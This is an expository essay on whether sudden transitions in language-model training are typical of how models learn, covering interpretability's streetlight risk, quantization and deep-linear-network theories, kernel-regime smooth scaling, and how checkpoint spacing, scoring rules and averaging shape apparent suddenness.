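# Are Sudden Transitions Representative of How Language Models Learn?

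## Sudden changes in training and the worry about studying them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. What the network does depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random. Developers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, and the model learns things like grammar and geography in the process, without developers programming them in. Some abilities seem to appear within a short stretch of training, and some of the best-known research on how these models work internally starts from these sudden changes. Whether such changes are typical of how language models learn is an open question.

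### Training, and looking inside the result

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program feeds the model a batch of text and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The error on a single token is its loss,

$$\ell_t = -\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. At one in a hundred it is 4.61, and at certainty it is zero. The program then works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss on the batch, moves every weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. The average of $\ell_t$ over all the tokens of a dataset is the aggregate loss, and this is the curve that developers usually watch.

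Training a language model takes many steps. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in words missing from a sentence instead of predicting the next one. They analysed the first 300,000 steps, each covering 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. Nobody can inspect a model after every step of a run that long, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each checkpoint is a working model that researchers can test or take apart just like the finished one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit publicly released series of checkpoints with making the systematic study of training possible. One such series is Pythia, whose training text is also public.

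*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those mechanisms. They consider a network's decision-making understood if knowledge of its inner workings lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical end such as controlling it. A common approach is reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler components, form hypotheses about what each one does and how they interact, and then test them. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or the breakdown.

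Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A researcher might notice that a certain head links adjectives to the nouns they modify, guess that the model relies on it for grammar, and switch it off to see whether the grammar suffers. Chen and colleagues consider such tests limited. A structure in a finished model may be a side effect of training and serve no function. Switching it off may do damage only because it has become entangled with other parts. Even a clean result can't establish whether the model needed the component in order to learn, because it bears only on whether the model needs it now. Answering that question requires studying the training run as well as the finished model.

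This work is slow. Barez and colleagues list researcher time, computing power and experimental complexity among its main burdens. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely a qualitative science that relies more on human judgement than on simple governing laws. Because the field advances through laborious case studies, its findings depend a great deal on which cases researchers pick.

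### A smooth average with sudden parts

A language model's aggregate loss falls steeply early in training, while the model learns such things as which tokens are common, and then declines slowly and almost smoothly. The model's score on one particular ability can follow a different path, staying near the level of guessing for a good part of the run, then climbing within a short interval and leveling off. The standard example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. According to Barez and colleagues, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, and the aggregate loss showed only a small bump.

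The two lines don't contradict each other. Suppose an ability helps with one token in a thousand, and the model acquires it all at once, which cuts the loss on those tokens by 2. The aggregate loss then falls by 0.002, too little to notice on the chart. A few hundred such events scattered over the run would look much like a smooth slope, but so would a small, steady improvement in every ability. So a smooth aggregate loss is not evidence of either gradual learning or hidden jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that hidden jumps are frequent, but it had to break down the average loss to show this.

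Occasionally a change is large enough to show in the average loss. Chen and colleagues found a steep drop in BERT's loss, spanning 20,000–30,000 steps, in every run they compared. The drop took up at most a tenth of the training they analysed.

A change of this kind is a discrete transition: it takes up a small part of training, with little change before or after. Other names in the literature are phase transition, breakthrough and abrupt learning. Gradual acquisition is improvement spread over a large part of training, with no short interval that accounts for most of it. The boundary between them is less firm than the words suggest. To put a date on a breakthrough in some score $f$, Chen and colleagues use the formula

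$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \, \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big],$$

which picks out the step $t$ where the slope over the next $\Delta$ steps exceeds the slope over the previous $\Delta$ steps by the most. For a score that lies flat and then shoots up, that is the foot of the climb. The formula will also return a date for a score that bends only slightly, because any series of measurements has a largest bend somewhere. It locates a transition once somebody has good reason to think there is one. How short the interval must be, and how flat the line on either side of it, remains a matter of judgement.

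### The streetlight

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where searching is easy. The name comes from a joke, which O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced as far back as the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill. The man says he lost it on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in Copley Square because the light is better there. Later versions usually make him a drunk under a streetlight looking for his keys or wallet. By the 1960s the story was being used as a warning about method in the social sciences.

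Medical research has gone wrong in this way. Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* recounts how drugs that steadied the heartbeat became the standard treatment for heart-attack patients across the United States. In the early 1990s, cardiologists realized that the drugs were killing about 56,000 of those patients a year. Doctors could measure an irregular heartbeat immediately, but deaths took longer to show up in the figures, and cardiologists had overlooked them.

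The parallel with language models is worrying but inexact. The cardiologists tracked the wrong quantity, whereas interpretability researchers may be studying real mechanisms correctly, but in an unrepresentative sample. The man in the joke also knows he dropped his money on Atlantic Avenue, while nobody yet knows where most of a language model's learning takes place. Sudden transitions are therefore a reasonable place to start, since they are easier to study, but it would be a mistake to assume that what researchers find there holds for the rest of training.

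Sharp changes attract researchers because they are easier to study. Researchers can look closely at a few thousand training steps instead of hundreds of thousands. They can also compare two checkpoints of the same model, close together in training, one without the ability and one with it. The components that changed between them are candidates for the mechanism, and the list may be short enough to check. Researchers can even rerun the training, intervene just before the change, and see whether the ability still appears. All of this is harder when the model learns gradually. Nearly everything else in the network also changes between a checkpoint where the model is poor at something and one where it is good, and there is no obvious moment to intervene.

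Kangaslahti and colleagues write that because the loss is smooth for most of training, the visible breaks stand out, and researchers have treated them as "isolated curiosities" while considering the rest of training predictable. Earlier work also tended to start from a skill defined in advance and then search its curve for a sudden change. Skills that nobody thought to name and measure, or that the model learned slowly, are therefore less likely to become case studies, so we can't use the resulting papers to estimate how common sudden learning is. The streetlight risk is the danger of drawing general conclusions from cases chosen because they are easy to study.

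### Three questions that are easy to run together

How often transitions occur does not show whether the mechanisms behind them are typical or whether researchers should study them. Each of those claims needs its own evidence. A rare event can work in the same way as a common one, and an event that is both rare and unusual can still be the one that matters most. Likewise, even if transitions are everywhere, the mechanisms found at them may not be typical.

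To measure how much of learning is abrupt, researchers would need to take a large sample of tokens, chosen without regard to whether anything interesting happens to them, and record the loss on each one at many checkpoints. They would then count how many of these per-token loss curves fall mostly within one short interval, having fixed in advance how short it must be. The checkpoints would have to be close together. If the developers saved one only every 10,000 steps, an improvement spread evenly over 9,000 steps could look like a single jump. The answer also depends on whether researchers count abilities or measure their share of the fall in loss. If nine abilities in ten arrive abruptly but the tenth accounts for most of the fall, learning is mostly abrupt by the first measure and mostly gradual by the second. Even a gradual curve on a single token may hide abrupt changes, because predicting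 that token may draw on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that several sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

To help find out whether abruptly learned mechanisms resemble gradually learned ones, researchers could reverse-engineer both kinds in the same models, using the same methods and standard of proof. They could then compare how many components each mechanism involves, whether removing those components destroys the ability, and whether the same mechanism forms again when training starts from different random weights. Surveying loss curves would not settle the question, because two tokens can have the same curve even if the model predicts them using quite different mechanisms.

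There is some reason to suspect that mechanisms learned suddenly differ from those learned gradually. Chen and colleagues measured a steep fall in their model's complexity just before attention heads that track grammar suddenly appeared. They took this as consistent with the idea that a structure must be simple for humans to interpret it. But they studied one structure in one kind of model, and they inferred the link between simplicity and interpretability from the curve without testing it separately. There is also some reason to doubt that mechanisms divide into sudden and gradual kinds, since Barez and colleagues warn that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism underneath it develops gradually. A matched comparison could also have a streetlight effect of its own, because the gradually learned mechanisms that researchers manage to reverse-engineer will tend to be the ones that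 are easier to understand.

One possible reason to study transitions, even if they are rare, is that they offer clean ground truth. A researcher with a new method for detecting when a mechanism forms can test it on a transition whose timing is already known. Evidence that methods which pass this test also work on gradual acquisition would support using transitions this way. Whether transitions are worth studying therefore depends partly on how closely mechanisms that form suddenly resemble those that form gradually, and also on what researchers could have learned by spending the same time on other work.

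The other possible reason to study sudden transitions is early warning, for which it matters much less whether they resemble the rest of learning. If a hazardous ability can appear after a small amount of further training, then, as Barez and colleagues argue, tests on an earlier checkpoint give limited assurance about the finished model. A single such transition could matter far more than its share of the aggregate loss suggests. Evidence that early warning works would be a record of forecasts in which researchers see a signal inside the model, state in advance that a certain ability is coming, and count the misses and false alarms. In nearly all demonstrations so far, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers instead identified the completed mechanism after training and then looked for earlier traces of it in the saved checkpoints. Because the ability appeared in all of these cases,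 they cannot show how often the same signal would occur without the ability following.

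## What theory says about steps and smooth curves

Over a wide range, a language model's aggregate loss roughly follows a smooth curve called a power law, shrinking by about the same factor each time developers make the network ten times larger or train it for ten times longer. Some theorists start from sudden steps and show that enough of them add up to this curve, while others derive it without any steps.

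### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a small algorithm, such as one for continuing a numbered list. Their first hypothesis is that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that its loss depends only on which quanta it has. Their second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that a well-trained network learns those first. Their third is that the frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law, so a few help constantly and a great many very rarely.

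To get from these hypotheses to a loss curve, number the quanta from the most useful down. The chance that a randomly chosen prediction needs quantum $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is $b$ before the network has that quantum and $a$ afterwards. Once the network has the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

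$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

The loss that further learning could still remove is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The exponent drops from $\alpha+1$ to $\alpha$ because this loss is a sum over all the quanta the model has not yet learned.

If $\alpha = 0.5$, about 38% of predictions need the most useful quantum, 14% need the second, and only 0.04% need the hundredth. Going from 100 quanta to 10,000 cuts the remaining loss tenfold, but the individual steps quickly become tiny. Acquiring one more quantum removes about 0.5% of the remaining loss for a network with 100 quanta, and 0.005% for a network with 10,000. So the theory predicts that someone watching the aggregate loss could see the first few steps, then only a slope.

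Predicting the loss curve over training time requires a further assumption about how long each quantum takes to learn. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps could be proportional to $1/p_k$, since rarer quanta provide less training signal. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the time to reach quantum $n$ then grows as $n^{1.5}$, so the number of quanta learned grows as $t^{2/3}$. The remaining loss falls as $t^{-1/3}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as much training.

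Real language models improve far more slowly than this example. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss falls with network size with an exponent of about 0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, that exponent equals $\alpha$, and halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. They also tried to test the third hypothesis directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly each one's loss depended on the weights of the smallest Pythia model. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of roughly 1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, while the theory predicts 1.08. This result supports the theory only weakly, because an exponent of 1.24 means that $\alpha$ is 0.24, and halving the remaining loss would then take only 18 times as many quanta.

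The assumption about learning time is also doubtful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten times, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the first. They used Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the adjustment to each weight. In a simplified model, they found that learning time is roughly proportional to $1/p_k$ under plain gradient descent but grows more slowly under Adam as skills become rarer. If every quantum took the same time regardless of its frequency, the loss in the example above would fall as $t^{-1/2}$ instead of $t^{-1/3}$. When Liu and colleagues gave their simplified model more skills, it often learned only the first few cleanly one after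 another, and the rest followed somewhat smoother curves.

Quanta probably also depend on one another, which the derivation ignores. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects to this, and also notes that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact and often find groups that match no skill a person would recognise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) solves part of the problem by ranking each quantum by how often it is needed, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned.

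### How a single step can arise

The quantization model assumes that networks learn in steps but doesn't explain why they would. Gradient descent changes each weight a little at a time, so it isn't obvious why a network would improve suddenly.

The simplest known answer comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies a network with two layers of weights whose outputs are just weighted sums of its inputs. The network is too simple for practical use, but it can learn to associate one set of things with another, such as living things with their properties. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The training data contain a strong pattern that separates animals from plants, and weaker ones that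 separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. These patterns are the modes of the data, and each has a strength $s$.

Under suitable starting conditions the network learns each mode independently of the others. How well it has learned a mode depends on one number $a$ from the first layer and one number $b$ from the second, and learning is complete when their product $u = ab$ reaches $s$. Gradient descent changes them according to

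$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant set by the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product obeys $\tau\, du/dt = 2u(s-u)$, and the solution is a logistic curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}.$$

Here $u_0$ is the starting value. The curve stays close to zero for a while, climbs, and levels off at $s$.

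With $s = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.001$, the network gets halfway to its final value after about 3.5 time constants. It passes 10% at 2.4 and 90% at 4.6, so the main part of the rise lasts about 2.2 time constants, nearly half the time it takes to reach 90%. Even this textbook transition is therefore far from instantaneous, though it would look like a jump on a chart of a much longer run.

Starting closer to zero lengthens the wait but does not change the rise. The table also includes a network with a single layer of weights, which Saxe and colleagues used for comparison. All times are in units of $\tau$, for a mode of strength 1.

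| Layers of weights | Starting value | Halfway point | Time from 10% to 90% | That time as a share of the time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $10^{-3}$ | 3.5 | 2.2 | 48% |
| Two | $10^{-6}$ | 6.9 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Two | $10^{-12}$ | 13.8 | 2.2 | 15% |
| One | $10^{-3}$ | 0.7 | 2.2 | 95% |

The single-layer network improves fastest at the start and then slows down. At this strength, its rise takes exactly as long as the two-layer network's, so the second layer adds a delay but does not make the rise any faster. Saxe and colleagues proved that as the starting value shrinks towards zero, the fraction of total learning time taken up by the transition goes to zero in the two-layer network and to one in the single-layer network. But the delay grows only logarithmically as the starting value shrinks. For the rise to take up a twentieth of the time to 90%, the starting value would have to be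 around $10^{-37}$.

A mode's strength also affects when it rises and how long the rise takes. A mode of strength 0.1 that starts from the same 0.001 reaches its halfway point after 23 time constants, and its rise takes 22. A researcher who called a change sudden only if it finished within a fixed number of training steps could count the strong mode as sudden and the weak one as gradual, although both follow the same equation.

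Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on the same task and got similar curves, though they expected this to depend on the problem. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the modes still arrive one after another when training uses random batches of data, but each takes longer. These results show that small, steady adjustments can produce a plateau and then a rapid rise. They don't establish whether language models learn this way, because nobody has solved the corresponding equations for them.

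### Parts that need each other

The delay occurs because $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ grows at a rate proportional to $a$. While both are close to zero, increasing either one barely helps, so training hardly changes them. Each small gain in one then speeds up the other, and growth accelerates until the product gets close to its target.

An attention head has to find the right earlier position in the text, read the right information there, and pass it on in a form that later layers can use. A separate set of weights handles each job, so if one set is still random, the head may well be nearly useless however good the others are.

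Adding more parts makes the wait longer but barely changes how long the rise takes. Suppose the output is a product of several numbers, each starting at 0.1, and the product has to reach 1. With one number, the output gets halfway after 0.6 time constants. With two numbers it takes 2.3, and with three it takes 9.1. The rise from 10% to 90% takes between 2.0 and 2.2 time constants in all three cases.

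This process has only one solution, and $u$ moves towards it continuously from the first step. In physics, by contrast, "phase transition" often suggests a system that leaves one stable state for another, as water does when it freezes. The starting region near zero is a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat and the network changes slowly, but it is not a different way of doing the task. So an S-shaped curve does not by itself show that a network has replaced one method with another. That may still happen in some cases, but researchers would have to find both methods inside the network to show it.

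The equations also suggest which abilities are likely to appear suddenly. The plateau is long when several parts have to work together and all of them start near zero. If the network can build an ability by adjusting parts that already partly work, the starting value is high and there is hardly any plateau. For example, a mode that starts at 30% of its final strength reaches 50% in about 0.4 time constants. This is an extrapolation from a very simple model, but if it holds for language models, a researcher who chooses cases because they show a sharp transition will study too many mechanisms built from scratch out of interdependent parts, and too few that the network developed by refining existing ones.

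### Proving that steps add up to a smooth curve

Together, the two ideas give a complete account, in which mutual dependence produces individual steps and a power law of frequencies or strengths spreads them out over training. For a long time this account was plausible but unproven for networks whose parts could interfere with each other.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied a small network learning to imitate another, the teacher, whose output is a sum of many separate neurons of decreasing importance. If the importance of the $p$-th neuron is proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above one half, the learner learns it at a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$. The learner makes almost no progress on that neuron until shortly before that time, and has nearly finished shortly afterwards. The total error meanwhile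 falls smoothly, as a power law in time with exponent $(1-2\beta)/\beta$, until the learner runs out of neurons. With $\beta = 1$, for example, the network learns the $p$-th neuron at a time proportional to $p$, and the error falls in proportion to $1/t$.

Ren and colleagues go beyond the quantization model by deriving both the sudden steps and their near-independence from gradient descent itself. Their derivation requires strong conditions. The inputs are random noise, the teacher's neurons don't overlap, the learner's weights start out tiny, and the neurons respond in a way that guarantees a long plateau before the learner matches each of the teacher's. Text meets hardly any of these conditions. The result shows that a network trained in the ordinary way can have hidden steps beneath a smooth curve, but it doesn't show how common they are.

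*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) makes the more general point that if a network learns individual features in steps, steps of the right sizes at the right times can add up to any learning curve that only goes down. The fact that this theory fits the curve we observe is therefore not evidence for it, because it could fit any falling curve.

### The same curve without any steps

One family of smooth theories treats learning as approximating a function with ever smaller pieces. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) assume that the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions, far fewer than the raw data have, and that a network with $N$ weights in effect divides this surface into about $N$ patches, each about $N^{-1/d}$ across. If the network fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the patch's width, so the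 squared error, and with it the loss, falls as $N^{-4/d}$. With eight dimensions the exponent is 0.5, as in the worked example above. The exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models would require about 48 dimensions. In this theory, each additional weight makes the whole approximation slightly more accurate, so there are no separate units that a network either has or lacks. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in small networks for which they could measure the dimension and the exponent independently, and also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

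That argument is about the size of the network. For training time, the usual smooth account relies on what theorists call the kernel regime, which describes very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. In this regime the network learns each mode along a simple exponential curve, which *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) writes as

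$$f_k(t) = w_k\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right).$$

Here $w_k$ is the final size of mode $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the speed at which the network learns it. Every mode improves fastest at the start, so there is no plateau. The remaining squared error is the sum of $w_k^2 e^{-2\lambda_k t}$ over all the modes. If both $w_k^2$ and $\lambda_k$ fall off as $k^{-1.5}$, then by time $t$ the network has largely learned the modes up to about $k = t^{2/3}$ and has learned very little of those far beyond, so the remaining error falls as $t^{-1/3}$.

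The quantization model gave this same curve for $\alpha = 0.5$, and the arithmetic is nearly the same. Both calculations rank many contributions, work out how far down the list training has got, and add up the rest. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes theories of discrete skills as the discrete form of the idea behind these kernel theories. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that both kinds of theory also give the same relation between the exponent of the ranking and the exponent of the loss, at least in the regime that most earlier work studied. So measuring the exponent more precisely would not tell us which is right. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) finds that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that the curve does not reveal the internal structure of the system that produced it.

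So even the exact shape of the aggregate loss is consistent with both hidden jumps and gradual learning. There are other reasons to doubt each account. In the kernel regime, a network's features stay fixed, but language models clearly build new ones during training, including induction heads. This counts against the simplest smooth theory, but it doesn't show that steps are the rule, because networks that learn features can follow many kinds of curve depending on their design and initialization. As for hidden jumps, Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They observe that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and concede that a smooth process might be a "more parsimonious" explanation than a large number of hidden quanta.

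### Where the theories disagree

The theories make different predictions about how quickly each individual piece of the loss is learned. They can be compared by the time it takes to learn 90% of a piece, divided by the time it takes to learn 10%. This ratio is 1.9 in the two-layer network that starts from 0.001, and 22 for a mode in the kernel regime. It would be 729 if the loss on a single token itself followed the $t^{-1/3}$ law all the way down to zero. Differences that large should be visible even in noisy data. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) looks for them by fitting S-shaped curves to the losses on individual tokens.

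Researchers could also vary the size of the starting weights. In the two-layer network, making the starting value ten times smaller delays a mode of strength 1 by about 1.15 time constants but barely changes the length of its rise. In the single-layer network, the same change makes practically no difference. If an ability in a language model appeared later when training started from smaller weights, but then rose just as fast, that would suggest the ability involves parts that depend on each other. The result would be harder to interpret than in the toy networks, because smaller starting weights would also affect everything else in the language model.

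Neither test is decisive against the quantization model as it stands. As Minniti and colleagues note, a sharp drop on a task may come from one quantum or from several that arrived together. When prediction of a token improves gradually, a defender of the model can call the token polygenic, meaning that it depends on several quanta learned at different times. Michaud and colleagues used the shape of a token's curve to judge how many quanta it needs. Almost any token can be made to fit the model unless someone finds a way to count quanta without using the curve.

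## How measurement makes learning look sudden or gradual

The theories' predictions come from exact equations. For a real language model, researchers have scores from only a limited number of checkpoints, and they must choose a time axis, a scoring rule, and a set of examples or training runs to average over. These choices can make the same change look many times faster or slower.

### The time axis

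Researchers often draw training curves on a logarithmic axis, which can make the same change look gradual early in training and sudden later. Every tenfold increase in steps, or decade, has the same width on this axis. Suppose a model acquires an ability over 2,000 steps, which is 1.4% of the 143,000-step run used to train the Pythia models. If the change begins at step 1,000, it ends at step 3,000 and fills $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$ of a decade. If it begins at step 100,000, it fills only $\log_{10} 1.02 \approx 0.009$ of a decade. On a chart with three centimetres per decade, the early change is a slope 14 millimetres wide and the late one looks like a vertical line. Slow learning late in the run is also compressed. An improvement from step 10,000 to step 100,000 takes up 63% of the run, but it is no wider on the chart than one from step 100 to step 1,000.

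On a linear axis, how sudden a change looks depends on the length of the training run. A change that takes 2,000 steps spans a fifth of the chart in a 10,000-step run, but only 1.4% in a 143,000-step run, where it starts to look like a jump.

The ratio of the 90% learning time to the 10% learning time avoids this problem. It corresponds to a width on the logarithmic axis (the two-layer network's ratio of 1.9 is 0.28 of a decade), so it doesn't depend on the length of the run. But it makes late learning look sharp. An ability that climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 100,000 and 110,000 has a ratio of 1.1, well below the two-layer network's, even though the climb takes 10,000 steps. It makes sense to report both the ratio and the number of steps. Somebody deciding how often to test a model during training needs the number of steps, while the ratio is more useful for comparisons with theories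 in which all learning slows down over time.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Pythia has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. For most of the run, a change that takes less than 1,000 steps has at most one checkpoint inside it, so it looks instantaneous or nearly so. A change lasting 200 steps falls entirely between two checkpoints about four times in five, where it looks the same as a change lasting two steps.

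Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* when they dated the onset of simple abilities in Pythia, such as completing a repeated string. They found the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct next token the highest probability, and placed the onset midway between that checkpoint and the one before. In their examples, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so most of the rise took no more than about 1,000 steps. That is under 1% of the run and sudden by most standards. But 1,000 steps of Pythia training cover about two billion tokens, so the probability could still have climbed steadily over hundreds of steps.

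Wide gaps between checkpoints matter most early in training, when a lot changes within a few thousand steps. Induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models during a stretch of training that, in Pythia, would run from about step 1,250 to step 2,500 and contain only one checkpoint. Researchers who train their own models can test them more often, at least in short runs. Baherwani and colleagues also trained models with 160 million weights for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps.

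### The scoring rule

Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If an answer has ten parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. If the model also assigns probability $p$ to each correct token, the summed log loss is $-10\ln p$.

| Accuracy per part | Whole answer right | Expected number of errors | Summed log loss |
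|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 6.93 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 | 3.57 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 | 2.23 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

When accuracy per part reaches 80%, the model's expected errors have fallen from five to two and its loss has fallen by two thirds, but it gets only one answer in nine completely right. If accuracy per part rose at a constant rate from zero to 100% over a run, it would take 80% of the run to climb from 10% to 90%. The share of completely correct answers would make the same climb in about 20% of the run, close to the end.

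Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this criticism of "emergent abilities", which seem absent from small models and seem to appear abruptly in larger ones. Over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, depended on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that small tests hide weak abilities. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. They compared models of different sizes, but the same math applies to checkpoints of one model. They didn't claim that genuine emergent abilities are impossible.

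The main reply comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They followed three models through training and found that scores on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one English and one Chinese, stayed at the level of guessing until the aggregate loss fell to about 2.2. The flat stretch remained when they scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct choice, so the delay isn't always a product of all-or-nothing scoring. Past the threshold, though, the scores climbed gradually. The climb may have been even more gradual over time, because the scores were plotted against loss, and late in training even a small fall in loss can take many steps.

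An all-or-nothing scoring rule can also distort a curve only so much. An answer would need about 220 parts for a steady improvement in accuracy per part to look like a jump lasting 1% of the run. The rule could explain a fairly steep climb on ten-digit sums, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden rise in scores on short answers between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, unless accuracy per part also rose quickly.

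Continuous scores also affect how sudden learning looks. If the loss on a token fell at a constant rate from 10 to zero, its probability would stay below 5% for the first 70% of the run and then climb from 10% to 90% in about a fifth of it. A chart of probabilities can therefore look flat while the model improves steadily. Log loss has the opposite bias, because a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand lowers it as much as a rise from 1% to certainty, although only the second would change what the model writes. No scoring rule is neutral, so a change is better evidence of a sudden transition if it looks sharp under several rules rather than just one.

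### Averaging over examples and runs

Averaging scores across questions usually makes learning look more gradual, the opposite of what all-or-nothing scoring does. If a model takes 1,000 steps to learn each of 100 test questions, and starts learning them at points spread evenly over 100,000 steps, its average score will climb steadily for about 100,000 steps, a hundred times as long as it took to learn any one question. This can happen even within a narrow task. Baherwani and colleagues found that the onset of learning differed between examples of the same copying task, so they did most of their analysis on one example at a time.

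The average also retains very little information about how sharp the individual changes were. Let the width of a change be the standard deviation of the times at which its improvement occurs. If every example improves by the same amount along a curve of the same shape, then

$$\sigma_{\text{average}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{single}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{onset}}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{single}}$ is the width of one example's change and $\sigma_{\text{onset}}$ is the spread of the onsets. If the onsets have a spread of 10,000 steps and each change has a width of 300, the average has a width of 10,004. Making every change ten times slower increases that to only 10,440. A researcher would need to measure the average very precisely to notice this difference, and would also need to know the spread of the onsets.

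Researchers who study animals and people have long known about this problem. According to the neuroscience review *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky objected to group averages as early as the 1930s, and averaging has obscured how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's later warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. People learning to sort objects by a rule may discover it suddenly but at different times, and the average would then mix those who know the rule with those who don't. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn lists through repetition, notes that the evidence for gradual learning comes from data averaged over participants, which doesn't guarantee that any one person learns gradually.

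Another training run with a different random seed is the language-model equivalent of another participant. The seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on counting and addition with at least 200 seeds per size. On the counting task, performance jumped with model size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another, although the data and settings were the same. The researchers also reset parts of a small Qwen model in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of copies scored near zero because they couldn't follow the multiple-choice format, and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The copies still fell into separate clusters when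 the researchers measured log loss, so the split was not just a result of the scoring rule.

When runs split like this, the average score may not match that of any actual model. The median can mislead in the other direction by making a gradual change look sudden. If the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, the median jumps from failure to success while the average barely moves. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on the addition task, where the most common result jumped at a certain model size while the average rose more smoothly. But they compared finished models, and two clusters of final scores don't show how quickly the successful runs learned.

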